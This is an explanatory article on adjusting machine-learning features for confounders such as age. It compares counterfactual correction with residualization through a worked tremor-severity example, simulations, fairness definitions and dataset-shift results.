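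Dukart and colleagues tested the correction on 80 people with Alzheimer's disease and 79 healthy controls. A classifier labelled 83 per cent of the uncorrected scans correctly and did better on the corrected ones. However, the two groups had almost the same average age, so γ_YA was close to zero and ordinary residualization should have removed little of the disease's effect either. The benefit probably came from removing age-related variation within each group. Ageing and Alzheimer's disease change the brain in similar ways, which makes young patients and old controls easy to confuse.

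### Prediction error without dataset shift

A stronger covariance does not guarantee a better prediction, since the feature's variance matters too. For one feature F, a least-squares predictor and a large training set from the same population as the test set, the mean squared error is

MSE = Var(Y) − Cov(F, Y)²/Var(F)

X_c has variance γ_XY² + Var(W) = 0.60, and X_r has variance γ_XY²·(1 − γ_YA²) + Var(W) = 0.51. The table also gives each feature's covariance with age.

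| | Recorded tremor, X | Counterfactual, X_c | Residualized, X_r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple of age subtracted | 0 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Covariance with severity | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| Variance | 1 | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| Mean squared error | 0.452 | 0.583 | 0.799 |
| Covariance with age | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Covariance with age at fixed severity | 0.256 | 0 | −0.192 |

Removing the spurious association raises the error by 0.131. Residualization raises it by another 0.216 by removing part of the effect of severity.

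Chaibub Neto proved that, with unlimited training data and no dataset shift, counterfactual features never give a larger error than residualized ones when there is one confounder and either one or two features. Chaibub Neto conjectured that this holds for linear learners in general, reasoning that they can only use linear associations and X_c has the stronger association in every feature. A further conjecture is that counterfactual features do at least as well on classification accuracy and AUROC.

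For least-squares regression, a short argument covers any number of features and confounders. Let Σ be the covariance matrix of the features' noise terms, and let q = Γ_XYᵀ·Σ⁻¹·Γ_XY, which measures the combined strength of the outcome's effects relative to the noise. Let s = 1 − R². The covariance matrix of the counterfactual features is Σ + Γ_XY·Γ_XYᵀ, and that of the residualized features is Σ + s·Γ_XY·Γ_XYᵀ. Inverting them with the Sherman–Morrison formula gives

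MSE_c = 1 − q/(1 + q)

MSE_r = 1 − q/(1/s² + q/s)

Because s is at most 1, the second denominator is at least as large as the first, so MSE_r is at least as large as MSE_c. For the single tremor score, q is 0.25/0.35 = 0.71 and s is 0.64. These values reproduce the errors in the table.

As a hospital adds more and better measurements, q grows and MSE_c approaches 0. MSE_r instead approaches R², which is 0.36 in the example, because even perfect residualized measurements reveal only W_Y, the severity that age does not predict.

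This loss occurs only if the predictor does not receive age as an input. A linear predictor given both X_r and age can reconstruct the recorded tremor, so it can explain the same 56 per cent of the variance as one given the tremor and age. But it then uses the confounder directly, which defeats the purpose of the adjustment.

All these results assume large samples. In a small sample, the age coefficient from the regression on both age and severity is noisier, which could reverse the ordering of the errors.

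### Simulations without shift

Chaibub Neto checked the results on simulated data with two features and two confounders. Each experiment consisted of 1,000 simulations with randomly drawn coefficients. In the regression experiments, each dataset had 10,000 training and 10,000 test cases. The data followed the linear model in one version of these experiments, while in the other, squared confounders and a squared outcome determined the features, so the linear adjustment was wrong. In every simulation of both versions, the counterfactual features gave a mean squared error no larger than the residualized features did.

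The classification experiments used a binary outcome and binary confounders, with logistic regression as the classifier. Again, one version of the simulated data suited the linear adjustment and the other did not, because the outcome and confounders affected the features only through interactions. In every simulation, the classifier was at least as accurate with counterfactual features as with residualized ones.

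Confounding was strong in the regression experiments. Chaibub Neto drew both the confounders' effects on the outcome and the variance of the outcome's noise from the range 1 to 3. If all of these values are 2 and the confounders are uncorrelated, the confounders explain 80 per cent of the outcome's variance in the linear version, and residualization leaves only a fifth of each feature's covariance with the outcome. Weaker confounding would give a smaller gap between residualization and the counterfactual construction.

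The advantage of counterfactual features is also less clear in the non-linear regression version. There, the linear adjustment often failed to remove the confounders' influence from the predictions, and this influence helped prediction because all the simulated effects were positive. Some of the advantage may therefore have come from leftover confounding. But counterfactual features still did better than residualized ones when Chaibub Neto used a more flexible adjustment that did remove the influence.

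### Independence from the confounder, with and without the outcome

Residualization guarantees that the new feature is uncorrelated with the confounder. The counterfactual tremor still correlates with age through severity, with a covariance of γ_XY·γ_YA = 0.3. The counterfactual correction guarantees that age makes no difference among patients of equal severity, because X_c depends only on severity and W, and W is independent of age.

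For standardised age and severity, the covariance of a feature F with age at fixed severity is

Cov(F, A | Y) = Cov(F, A) − Cov(F, Y)·Cov(A, Y)

For X_c this is 0.3 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0. For X_r it is 0 − 0.32 × 0.6 = −0.192, so residualization introduces a dependence on age in the opposite direction. Two patients with a severity of 1 and W = 0, one of average age and one a standard deviation older, both have a counterfactual tremor of 0.5 and a predicted severity of 0.42. Their residualized tremors are 0.5 and 0.2, with predicted severities of 0.31 and 0.13, so the older patient appears less ill even though their true severity is the same.

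The formula also shows that Cov(F, A) and Cov(F, A | Y) can both be zero only if either the feature or age is uncorrelated with severity. So when age is correlated with severity, a feature cannot meet both goals and remain useful.

Chaibub Neto points out that the residualized feature, X_r, does not fit a diagram in which severity causes the tremor. X_r and age are unrelated overall but become related once severity is held fixed, which is how two separate causes of severity would behave. In general, residualization also removes only the linear correlation with age. Hamdan, Love and colleagues (2023), in *Confound-leakage*, warn that confound removal can leak information about the confounder to a predictor.

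*A cautionary tale for AI and machine learning in psychiatry* proposes a regression whose predictions must be uncorrelated with the confounders. *Invariant Feature Extraction Through Conditional Independence and the Optimal Transport Barycenter Problem* (2025) instead proposes extracting features whose distribution, given the outcome, does not depend on the confounder.

*Controlling for Omitted Variable Bias in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) gives a more general reason why removing all association with a covariate removes too much. It divides the input's contribution to the outcome into a part the covariate predicts and a remainder. Any function whose average is the same at every value of the covariate is at least as close to the remainder as to the full contribution, by mean squared distance, and the two distances differ by the mean square of the part the covariate predicts. Residualizing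 a trained network's features therefore does not recover the input's full contribution, so the paper instead includes the covariate in the model as a control variable.

### Counterfactual invariance and the causal direction

The independence condition to aim for depends on the direction of causation. In *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021) start from a requirement on individual cases. A predictor f is counterfactually invariant to a variable Z if changing Z, with all else fixed, never changes the prediction. Formally, f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′, where X(z) is the input as it would have been with Z set to z. For example, changing "Adam Sandler" to "Hugh Grant" in a film review should not change the star rating that a model predicts from it.

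Nobody observes the same review with two different values of Z, so Veitch and colleagues derive patterns that an invariant predictor must show in ordinary data:

| Causal structure | Required pattern |
|---|---|
| Outcome causes the features | Prediction independent of Z given Y |
| Features cause the outcome; Y and Z confounded, no selection | Prediction independent of Z |
| Features cause the outcome; Y and Z linked by selection, no confounding, association purely spurious | Prediction independent of Z given Y |

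In an anticausal task, the part of the input that Z does not influence is connected to Z only through the outcome, so holding the outcome fixed removes the connection. Unlike X_r, X_c has this required pattern. When the features instead cause the outcome, the outcome is a collider between them and Z, so holding it fixed would create an association.

These independences are necessary for counterfactual invariance but not sufficient, because they describe whole distributions, while invariance must hold in each case. *Results on Counterfactual Invariance* (2023) extends the derivation to general causal diagrams and describes the independences as one of the few testable implications of counterfactual invariance.

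To test the theory, Veitch and colleagues trained the language model BERT with one of two penalties. The marginal penalty grew with the difference between the distributions of predictions for Z = 0 and Z = 1. The conditional penalty grew with the same difference within each class of the outcome.

An anticausal test on Amazon reviews used altered spellings of "the" and "a" to encode a random Z correlated with the review score. When the encoding was switched, the conditional penalty reduced the share of changed predictions to 1.4 per cent, while the best result with the marginal penalty was 2.8 per cent. A strong marginal penalty also reduced accuracy. In a second anticausal test, the model predicted a product's category from its reviews, and Z was the reviewer's sentiment. Here the marginal penalty made the model more sensitive to swaps of positive and negative adjectives.

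When the task was to predict how many readers would find a review helpful, with sentiment again as Z, models trained with the marginal penalty kept their accuracy best as the association between sentiment and helpfulness changed. The text causes the outcome in this task, because readers vote after reading the review.

These experiments penalised a network's predictions rather than subtracting anything from its inputs, so they are indirect evidence about X_c and X_r. They do show that training a model to satisfy the wrong independence condition can make it worse.

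### The parallel with fairness

If Z is a protected attribute such as sex or race, the two independence conditions are well-known definitions of fairness. Demographic parity requires predictions to be independent of the attribute, while equalized odds requires this independence only among people with the same true outcome.

Suppose a disease is twice as common in men as in women. Demographic parity requires a diagnostic score to have the same distribution in both sexes, which hides the real difference in risk. Equalized odds lets men score higher on average, but requires equally ill men and women to have the same distribution of scores. A predictor trained on X_c satisfies equalized odds if the linear model is correct. One trained on X_r is only guaranteed to give scores uncorrelated with sex. For a linear predictor, this means that men and women have the same average score, which is weaker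 than demographic parity.

Veitch and colleagues note that counterfactual invariance to a protected attribute amounts to counterfactual fairness, under which a person's prediction would be the same had the attribute been different. Their theorem implies that this leads to demographic parity in some causal structures and equalized odds in others. They leave open whether choosing a fairness definition based on causal structure is ethically sound. Someone who thinks discrimination caused the difference in recorded outcomes may prefer demographic parity even in an anticausal task.

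### When residualization is the right choice

Residualization is the better method for measuring what a measurement adds to a confounder that is already known. Chyzhyk and colleagues give the example of whether a brain scan helps diagnose Alzheimer's disease beyond what the patient's age reveals. A scan is expensive and learning a patient's age costs nothing, so the information they share doesn't justify paying for the scan.

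In the tremor example, age alone explains 36 per cent of the variance in severity, and the residualized tremor alone explains 20.1 per cent. Because age and the residualized tremor are uncorrelated, these shares add up to the 56.1 per cent that tremor and age explain together, so 20.1 per cent is what measuring the tremor adds to age. The counterfactual tremor explains 41.7 per cent, but part of this overlaps with what age explains.

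Snoek and colleagues also asked this kind of question about brain size. Their comparison excluded correction methods fitted to a single class, such as that of Dukart and colleagues, because those methods do not separate the sources of information behind a prediction. Chaibub Neto's conclusion that causality-aware adjustment can safely replace linear residualization applies to anticausal prediction with linear learners, not to this use.

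Residualization also removes the right amount when the features cause the outcome and the confounder affects both. None of the association between the confounder and the feature then runs through the outcome, so regressing the feature on the confounder alone estimates the confounder's effect correctly. If X were a patient's exposure to a toxin instead of a symptom, with the same correlations as before (0.74 between exposure and severity, 0.7 between exposure and age, and 0.6 between age and severity), age's effect on exposure would be the full 0.7. Regressing exposure on both age and severity would give an age coefficient of 0.4, and subtracting only 0.4 times age would leave some of age's influence in the feature. A predictor trained on exposure residualized on age alone would have a slope of 0.32/0.51 = 0.63, which is the effect of exposure on severity in this model.

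## Applying the correction to new data and under shifted populations

The prediction errors compared so far apply to new patients from the same population as the training data. A tool built at hospital 1 may also have to work at hospital 2, on patients whose severity nobody knows yet.

### Correcting a new case

To correct a new patient's tremor, the hospital subtracts age's contribution, using the coefficient that the regression estimated from the training data (the hat marks an estimate):

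X_c,new = X_new − γ̂_XA·A_new

With several confounders, it subtracts one such term for each. The corrected tremor then goes into the predictor that was trained on corrected tremors.

Suppose a patient at hospital 2 is one standard deviation younger than average (A = −1) and has a tremor of 0.5. The corrected tremor is 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9, and multiplying by the slope of 0.83 gives a predicted severity of 0.75. The predictor trained on raw tremors gives only 0.37 because it doesn't adjust for the patient's youth, which weakens the tremor. If the patient's noise term W is 0.2, the true severity is 1.4.

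Substituting the equation for the tremor shows what the corrected value contains:

X_new − γ̂_XA·A_new = γ_XY·Y_new + W_new + (γ_XA − γ̂_XA)·A_new

The last term disappears if the estimate is accurate and age affects new patients as it did those in the training data. The hospital therefore needs each new patient's age but not the severity. Chaibub Neto and colleagues expect the method to be most useful in diagnosis, where clinics usually record age, sex and race. If a clinic does not record age and enters the average for everyone, it subtracts nothing, and the predictor receives uncorrected tremor values.

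The other requirement is that P(X | A, Y) is the same in the new population. In the linear model, this means γ_XA, γ_XY and the distribution of W do not change. Suppose hospital 2 uses a different accelerometer, and age's coefficient there is 0.6 instead of 0.4. Subtracting 0.4·A then leaves 0.2·A in the feature, and the mean squared error at hospital 2 is 0.73 instead of 0.58.

The new measurements should also be standardised with the training data's means and standard deviations. Tremors vary less at hospital 2, with a standard deviation of 0.72. If the hospital used its own standard deviation, every score would grow by 39 per cent, and the coefficient of 0.4, which comes from the training data, would no longer be correct.

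The hospital can correct a single patient's tremor measurement immediately, because the correction needs no data from its other patients. The method also needs only one training set. Chaibub Neto contrasts this with invariant prediction, a family of methods that compare several training sets from different environments to find associations that hold in all of them.

### The squared error when age and severity are linked differently

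Let b be the slope that a linear predictor learned in training, and F the feature it receives in the new population. If all variables have mean 0, the expected squared error is

MSE = Var(Y) + b²·Var(F) − 2b·Cov(F, Y)

The variance and covariance here are those of the new population. For the recorded tremor they are

Var(X) = γ_XY²·Var(Y) + γ_XA²·Var(A) + 2·γ_XY·γ_XA·Cov(A, Y) + Var(W)

Cov(X, Y) = γ_XY·Var(Y) + γ_XA·Cov(A, Y)

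Both contain Cov(A, Y), the link between age and severity, so the error changes when that link does. For the corrected tremor they are

Var(X_c) = γ_XY²·Var(Y) + Var(W)

Cov(X_c, Y) = γ_XY·Var(Y)

Neither contains Cov(A, Y) or Var(A), so the error is the same however age and severity are linked and however widely ages vary.

The slope b is fixed by the time the predictor reaches hospital 2, and the formula applies to any slope, so correcting only the training data is not enough. That correction gives a slope of 0.83, free of the spurious association, but the predictor multiplies it by recorded tremors, which still contain 0.4·A. Chaibub Neto and colleagues consider this point underappreciated in machine learning, where many adjustment methods process only the training data. Studies that use phones and wearable sensors often balance both the training and test sets, but this has the same weakness.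 Balancing the test set gives an estimate of how well a stable predictor could do, but it does not make the predictor stable for the unbalanced patients it is later used on.

Chaibub Neto extends the argument beyond linear models and squared error. Any performance measure depends on the true outcomes and the predictions, and the predictions depend on the test features. If the confounder influences those features, expected performance depends on the joint distribution of the confounder and the outcome, regardless of the training data. If the features depend only on the outcome and noise, expected performance can still change with P(Y), but not with P(A | Y).

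### Six predictors in three populations

A second form of the error makes it easier to compare methods. Suppose a predictor uses both the recorded tremor and age, so that its prediction is b·X + c·A. All the methods below have this form, since subtracting a multiple of age from the tremor is one way of giving age a weight. Substituting the equation for the tremor gives

MSE = (1 − b·γ_XY)²·Var(Y) + b²·Var(W) + k²·Var(A) − 2k·(1 − b·γ_XY)·Cov(A, Y)

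where k = b·γ_XA + c is the amount by which the prediction rises when age rises by one unit and severity and W stay the same. The link between age and severity appears only in the last term, multiplied by k. The counterfactual method sets c = −b·γ_XA, which makes k zero.

The table applies this formula to the tremor example. Every predictor learned its slope at hospital 1, where the correlation between age and severity is 0.6. Only this correlation differs between the populations, and both variances stay at 1. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) calls such a change "provenance shift" when the confounder is the source of the data, such as the hospital a clinical note came from.

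| Predictor | k | Error at +0.6 | Error at 0 | Error at −0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded tremor | 0.30 | 0.452 | 0.676 | 0.900 |
| Correction of training data only | 0.33 | 0.461 | 0.694 | 0.928 |
| Recorded tremor, with age as a second input | 0.41 | 0.439 | 0.778 | 1.117 |
| Residualized with the training coefficient | −0.19 | 0.799 | 0.644 | 0.489 |
| Residualized afresh in each population | −0.19, 0, 0.19 | 0.799 | 0.609 | 0.799 |
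| Counterfactual tremor | 0 | 0.583 | 0.583 | 0.583 |

In all three populations, correcting only the training data gives a slightly larger error than no correction. It raises the slope from 0.74 to 0.83, and the larger slope also multiplies the part of the tremor that comes from age.

Adding age as an input gives the smallest error at hospital 1 and the largest at hospital 2, where the error of 1.117 is higher than the error from guessing the average severity for everyone. The regression relies on the association at hospital 1, where older patients tend to be sicker, but at hospital 2 they tend to be less sick.

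The residualized tremor shows the reverse pattern. If an analyst keeps the training coefficient, the prediction falls with age, which makes it less accurate at hospital 1 but more accurate at hospital 2. If the analyst estimates a new coefficient from each population's tremors and ages, the error depends on the square of the correlation, so it is equally high at +0.6 and −0.6.

### Stable, but not the best everywhere

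The counterfactual tremor has the smallest error of the six when the correlation between age and severity is between about −0.24 and 0.25. The recorded tremor is better above that range, and the tremor residualized with the training coefficient is better below it.

The counterfactual predictor limits the worst-case error when the correlation between age and severity is unknown. If the two are uncorrelated, the last term of the error formula is zero and any k other than zero adds to the error, so the counterfactual predictor is the best linear predictor that uses tremor and age. A regression on both variables after balancing the training data would find the same predictor. If the correlation could equally well be positive or negative, any k other than zero makes the error larger for at least one sign, so no other linear predictor from these two inputs has a lower worst-case error.

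Some information about the new population can reduce the error. Refitting the best linear predictor from tremor and age for each population in the table would give errors of 0.439, 0.583 and 0.439. A strong link between age and severity, whether positive or negative, makes age informative, provided the predictor uses the right sign.

Hospital 2 can even learn the sign without diagnosing anyone, as long as γ_XA and γ_XY are the same as at hospital 1. The covariance of tremor and age is γ_XA·Var(A) + γ_XY·Cov(A, Y). If the hospital measures this as 0.1 among its own patients, then 0.4 + 0.5·Cov(A, Y) = 0.1, so the covariance of age and severity is −0.6.

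Sun, Ebrahimi and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond Invariance*, developed a method of this kind for classifiers. They also assume that P(X | A, Y) is stable, and proceed as follows:

1. Train a classifier to predict the outcome and the confounder together, so that it gives a probability for each combination of the two.
2. Divide these probabilities by how common each combination was in the training data.
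3. Estimate how common each combination is in the new population, using a sample of its unlabelled inputs. The procedure starts from the training proportions, computes every new case's probabilities, averages them to get updated proportions, and repeats.
4. Multiply the result of step 2 by the new proportions and sum over the values of the confounder.

Sun and colleagues tested this on coloured images of handwritten digits and on chest X-rays, varying the correlation between confounder and class in the test data. An ordinary classifier became steadily less accurate as the correlation moved away from its training value. Classifiers trained to be invariant to the confounder had roughly constant accuracy. The adapted classifier outperformed the invariant ones and was most accurate when the correlation was strong in either direction. The refitted tremor predictor has the same pattern, with its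 largest error at zero correlation.

At deployment, Sun and colleagues' method requires a sample of inputs from each new population and well-calibrated probabilities, but not the confounder values of new cases. The counterfactual correction needs those values but works for one patient at a time. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that relying on the confounder may be problematic or forbidden, for instance when equal treatment is required.

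Zuo and Wang (2026), in *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection*, reach a similar conclusion for tasks in which some inputs cause the outcome. They cite several studies in which predictors restricted to causal or invariant inputs often did no better than ordinarily trained ones, even when the test and training populations differed substantially. Their explanation is that some causes are usually unrecorded and other inputs can stand in for them.

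In their example, the outcome is the sum of a recorded cause C₂, an unrecorded cause C₁ and noise. Another input, X, equals C₁ − C₂ plus noise. All the causes and noise terms have variance 1. Without a shift, the best linear predictor has a mean squared error of 2 using C₂ alone and 1.5 using both C₂ and X. The predictor that uses both gives X a weight of 0.5, so extra noise in X adds a quarter of its variance to the error. If that variance exceeds 2, the predictor that uses C₂ alone has the smaller error.

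The extra noise also changes the variance of X and its correlation with C₂, and anyone can measure both without knowing the outcomes. Zuo and Wang use such measurements to choose the inputs for each population. Their method improved on fixed sets of inputs in simulations and two applications, although the gain was small in the one that predicted income from census data.

Zuo and Wang also mention an argument by Salaudeen and others that many benchmarks favour ordinary training because useful spurious correlations still hold in their test populations.

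### Simulated shifts

Chaibub Neto tested the stability of counterfactual features in regressions with ten features and one confounder. In each of 1,000 replications, the training set had 1,000 cases and a covariance of 0.8 between confounder and outcome. Across nine test sets of the same size, this covariance fell from 0.8 to −0.8 in steps of 0.2 while the confounder's variance rose from 1 to 3. The effects of the confounder and the outcome on the features were drawn at random but were the same in training and test data, so P(X | A, Y) was stable.

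The comparison included no adjustment and two idealised adjustments applied only to the training data. Chaibub Neto simulated training features that the confounder did not influence for one, and a training outcome independent of the confounder, as if balancing had worked perfectly, for the other. Instability was measured as the standard deviation of a predictor's nine test errors within a replication.

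The counterfactual predictor's error varied only randomly across the nine test sets. The other predictors, including the two idealised adjustments, were less stable. The idealised adjustments were trained on data that were free of confounding by design, so their instability can only have come from the uncorrected test features.

In a second experiment, the variance of the outcome rose from 1 to 3 across the test sets while the confounder's variance stayed at 1. The counterfactual error now changed too, though less than the other errors. This follows from the error formula, which still contains Var(Y) when k is zero. In the tremor example, tripling the variance of severity would raise the counterfactual error from 0.58 to 1.26. The share of variance explained would also rise, from 42 to 58 per cent, so the larger error would not simply mean worse performance.

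Chaibub Neto ran a similar comparison with residualization, using one feature, 10,000 cases in each dataset and again 1,000 replications. The training covariance was a random value between −0.8 and 0.8, and the nine test sets covered the same range. Errors were fairly stable with the counterfactual feature but varied widely with the residualized one. When the outcome's variance also changed, errors became less stable with both features, but they were still much more stable with the counterfactual one.

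How much residualization varies depends on which cases the analyst uses to estimate the coefficient. Chaibub Neto's error formula assumes a new estimate from each test set, as in the fifth row of the table, but the paper describes residualization as fitting one regression to the training and test cases together. If hospitals 1 and 2 contributed equal numbers of patients to that regression, age and severity would be uncorrelated in the combined data. The regression on age alone would then give a coefficient of 0.4, and the residualized tremor would be identical to the counterfactual tremor. The two would differ if one hospital contributed more patients than the other.

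For classification, Chaibub Neto and colleagues simulated five features with a binary confounder and a binary outcome, and measured AUROC. The confounder and outcome had the same value in 90 per cent of training cases, a correlation of 0.8. That share fell to 10 per cent over the nine test sets, reversing the correlation. Across 1,000 replications, the counterfactual classifier was more stable than classifiers trained on unadjusted data, on corrected training data alone, or on training data matched so that confounder and outcome were unrelated.

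In a variant, the share of cases with a positive outcome also fell, from 50 to 10 per cent. This affected the results less than the change in outcome variance affected the regression results, because AUROC depends on the distribution of scores within each class but not on how common the classes are. For a classifier using counterfactual features, those distributions stay the same when P(A, Y) changes.

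### Parkinson's disease and a reversed link with age

Chaibub Neto and colleagues also tested the method on data from mPower, a study that recorded people's movements with smartphones. The task was to distinguish people with Parkinson's disease from people without it, and the confounder was age, divided into three groups. The features came from a neural network that processed the raw accelerometer recordings. A team had built the network for a public competition, where it placed second overall and first among deep learning entries. Chaibub Neto and colleagues corrected the features with the linear method, then trained logistic regression classifiers on them.

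To create a shift, they first set aside 900 cases chosen so that the association between age and diagnosis was the reverse of that in the full data. They split the rest into 2,933 training cases and 901 test cases with the same association as the training data. They repeated the whole procedure 100 times and compared five approaches:

| Approach | Training data | Test features |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | Corrected for age | Corrected for age |
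| Training correction only | Corrected for age | Unchanged |
| Matching | Random subset in which age and diagnosis are unrelated | Unchanged |
| Weighting | Some cases repeated until age and diagnosis are unrelated | Unchanged |
| No adjustment | Unchanged | Unchanged |

On the unshifted test set, the unadjusted classifier had the highest AUROC because age helped it recognise the disease. Its AUROC also fell the most when the association between age and disease was reversed. The counterfactual classifier's AUROC fell considerably less than those of the three classifiers that adjusted only the training data.

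The experiment shows that correcting the test features matters for real sensor data as well as simulated data. The test was favourable, though, because the researchers selected the shifted cases by age and diagnosis alone. All the recordings came from the same study, so age affected the features in the same way in the training and test data, apart from chance differences. That effect could differ between two clinics that use different devices or give patients different instructions, and the coefficient learned at one clinic would then be wrong at the other.

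## When the corrected features remain informative about the outcome

A corrected tremor is useful only if it is still informative about severity. In the linear model with normally distributed noise, the correction preserves all of the tremor's own evidence about severity and discards the information that age carries about severity.

### The evidence in a corrected feature

Among patients of a given age and severity, the density of the tremor is proportional to

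exp(−(X − γ_XA·A − γ_XY·Y)² / (2·Var(W)))

Tremor and age enter only through the difference X − γ_XA·A, which is X_c. Bayes' rule then gives

P(Y | X, A) ∝ exp(−(X_c − γ_XY·Y)² / (2·Var(W))) · P(Y | A)

The factor containing X_c is the evidence from the tremor, and P(Y | A) is the probability of each severity given age alone. A doctor who knows a patient's age therefore learns as much about severity from the corrected tremor as from the recorded one.

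That would also be true if we subtracted any other multiple of age from the tremor, since anyone who knows the age can add that multiple back. X_c is special because the tremor's factor no longer contains age, so a corrected tremor of 0.7 is the same evidence about severity at age 40 as at age 80. With the residualized tremor, the exponent would contain (X_r + 0.3·A − 0.5·Y)², so what a given value indicates about severity would still depend on age.

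The patient with A = 1 and a recorded tremor of 1.1 has X_c = 0.7. Based on the tremor alone, the most likely severity is 0.7/0.5 = 1.4, with a variance of 0.35/0.25 = 1.4. At hospital 1, patients of this age have an average severity of 0.6, and combining this with the tremor gives an estimate of 0.85. At hospital 2, where the average is −0.6, the estimate is 0.03. A predictor without access to age uses the overall average of 0 and predicts 0.58.

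This works only if the noise is independent of age and severity, though it need not be normal. If age also made tremors more variable, a corrected tremor of 0.7 would be weaker evidence in an old patient than in a young one, and X_c alone would no longer contain all the information about severity.

### Age as a second input

A linear learner that receives age as well makes the same predictions whichever version of the tremor it gets. The residualized tremor is X_c − 0.3·A, so the learner only has to change its weight on age:

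| Inputs | Weight on the tremor | Weight on age |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded tremor and age | 0.63 | 0.16 |
| Counterfactual tremor and age | 0.63 | 0.41 |
| Residualized tremor and age | 0.63 | 0.60 |

All three predict 0.85 for the example patient. (A penalty on large weights would make the predictions differ slightly, because the weights on age differ.) The choice between X_c and X_r therefore matters only when the analyst leaves age out of the predictor's inputs.

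### Features that the outcome does not affect

If severity had no effect on the tremor (γ_XY = 0), the recorded tremor would still have a covariance of 0.24 with severity through age. The corrected tremor would be pure noise, W, and a predictor trained on it would learn a slope of zero, which is correct because the original association was entirely spurious.

A feature that the outcome does not affect can still be worth keeping if the predictor also uses other features. Suppose a second sensor measures only the room's vibration, and its noise correlates at 0.8 with the noise in the tremor measurement. The predictor can use the second sensor to cancel part of the noise in the tremor measurement, which raises the share of variance in severity that the predictor explains from 42 to 67 per cent.

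### When the features cause the outcome

The regression behind X_c goes wrong if the features cause the outcome. Let X again be exposure to a toxin, with

X = α·A + E

Y = β·X + δ·A + V

where E and V are independent noise. An analyst who mistakes this for an anticausal task regresses exposure on age and severity. Among people of the same age, the slope of exposure on severity is

λ = β·Var(E) / (β²·Var(E) + Var(V))

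and the coefficient on age comes out as

α − λ·(δ + α·β)

instead of α. With the correlations of the tremor example, α is 0.7, λ is 0.5 and the total effect of age on severity, δ + α·β, is 0.6, so the coefficient is 0.4. Severity is a collider here. Among equally ill people, the older ones had less exposure than their age would suggest, because age itself accounts for some of their illness. Subtracting 0.4·A leaves 0.3·A in the exposure, and a predictor trained on the result has a slope of 0.83, although the true effect of exposure is 0.63.

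The error can even introduce a correlation with the confounder into a feature that had none. Suppose age and exposure are unrelated (α = 0), each has an effect of 0.5 on severity, and V has variance 0.5. Exposure needs no correction, but λ is 2/3 and the regression gives age a coefficient of −0.33. The corrected exposure is X + 0.33·A, which correlates with age although X does not.

Even removing the right amount of age's influence does not fully fix the approach. Chaibub Neto shows that in a causal task, a feature without age's influence has a covariance with the outcome of β·(1 − α²). In this example that is 0.32, while the causal effect β is 0.63. Training a predictor on this feature does give the right slope, because the feature's variance is only 1 − α², but the outcome still contains age's direct effect.

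A more natural approach in a causal task is to regress the outcome on the features and the confounder together, as *Controlling for Omitted Variable Bias in Deep Neural Networks* does for image classifiers. To predict for a new case, the method averages its predictions over the confounder values in the training data. If the confounder's distribution in the target population is known, the average can use that distribution instead.

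The researchers tested the method on real data by predicting heavy drinking from brain scans in UK Biobank, a British health database. They resampled the training data so that age and drinking were linked, and the test data so that they were not. An ordinary network had an AUROC of about 0.70 when trained on data without the link, and about 0.62 when trained on data with it. Controlling for age recovered most of the loss, but only when the researchers fitted the network and its final layer on different people. The method does not depend on whether drinking changes the brain or the brain influences drinking.

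However, stability depends on the direction of causation between the feature and the outcome. Tremor is an effect of severity. If this method were applied to it, the predictor would keep the weight of 0.63 on the recorded tremor and replace the patient's age with the average. The recorded tremor still contains 0.4·A, so the mean squared error would be 0.47 at hospital 1 and 0.88 at hospital 2. The counterfactual predictor's error is 0.58 at both hospitals.

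### Confounders that nobody measured

An unmeasured confounder leaves its own influence in the features, and it also spoils the correction for the measured ones.

Suppose exposure to a pesticide strengthens the tremor by 0.3 and has a correlation of 0.4 with severity and zero with age. If the pesticide is left out of a regression of tremor on age and severity, the coefficient for severity is 0.69 instead of 0.5, because it includes part of the pesticide's effect. The coefficient for age is 0.29 instead of 0.4. Among equally ill patients, the older ones tend to have had less pesticide exposure, because age explains some of their illness. Their lower exposure weakens their tremor, which reduces the estimated effect of age.

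Writing r for the correlation between age and severity, and c for that between pesticide and severity, the error in the age coefficient is

−γ_XU·r·c / (1 − r²)

where γ_XU is the pesticide's effect on the tremor. At r = 0.6 the error is −0.11. At r = 0.9 it is −0.57, so the estimated coefficient has the wrong sign and the correction makes the confounding by age worse. *The Role of Measured Covariates in Assessing Sensitivity to Unmeasured Confounding* (2026) discusses the same problem for regressions in general: under strong collinearity, an unmeasured variable linked to one regressor also biases the coefficient of the other.

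Residualization is less fragile in this one respect. A regression on age alone still gives 0.7, because the pesticide is unrelated to age. Both methods leave the pesticide's spurious contribution in the feature.

### When the confounder nearly determines the outcome

To separate the effect of age from that of severity, the regression needs patients in whom the two do not go together. With n patients, the variance of the estimated age coefficient is about

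Var(W) / (n·(1 − r²))

At r = 0.96, the standard error with 100 patients is 0.21. For a true coefficient of 0.4, the 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about 0 to 0.8. An analyst would need nearly 1,300 patients to get the precision that 100 give when age and severity are unrelated.

The usual accuracy check does not reveal this problem, because when the regression overestimates the effect of age, it tends to underestimate the effect of severity by a similar amount. The sum of the two coefficients has a standard error of only 0.06 in the same sample. Where old age and severe disease keep occurring together, predictions depend almost entirely on this sum, so offsetting errors in the two coefficients show up only in a population where age and severity no longer occur together.

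When the correlation is exactly 1, A equals Y and the equation for the tremor becomes X = 0.9·A + W. Coefficients of 0.4 for age and 0.5 for severity then fit the data as well as 0.9 and 0, or any other pair with the same sum. Some software still returns estimates, for instance by dropping one variable or splitting the effect evenly, but they depend on the software's convention because the patients' data can't determine the two coefficients separately.

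If every old patient is severely ill and every young patient mildly ill, the two age groups do not overlap in severity, and their averages cannot separate the effect of age from that of severity. Adding some young patients with severe disease is enough for the additive model, since comparing them with the old severe patients isolates the effect of age. But checking whether age adds the same amount to the tremor at both levels of severity also requires old patients who are mildly ill.

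The counterfactual method has an advantage over regressing the outcome on the features, because the amount of information a feature contains about the confounder is not a problem in itself. When the outcome is regressed on an image and the confounders, *Controlling for Omitted Variable Bias in Deep Neural Networks* proves that the squared error in the estimated image effect is at most 1/(1 − ρ²) times the model's avoidable prediction error, where ρ is the highest correlation between any function of the image and any function of the confounders. In its simulations, the estimates converged more slowly the more an image revealed about the confounder, and did not converge at all when it revealed everything. Brain scans reveal a good deal about age, but the counterfactual method puts the feature on the left-hand side of the regression, so only the correlation between age and severity inflates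 the error.

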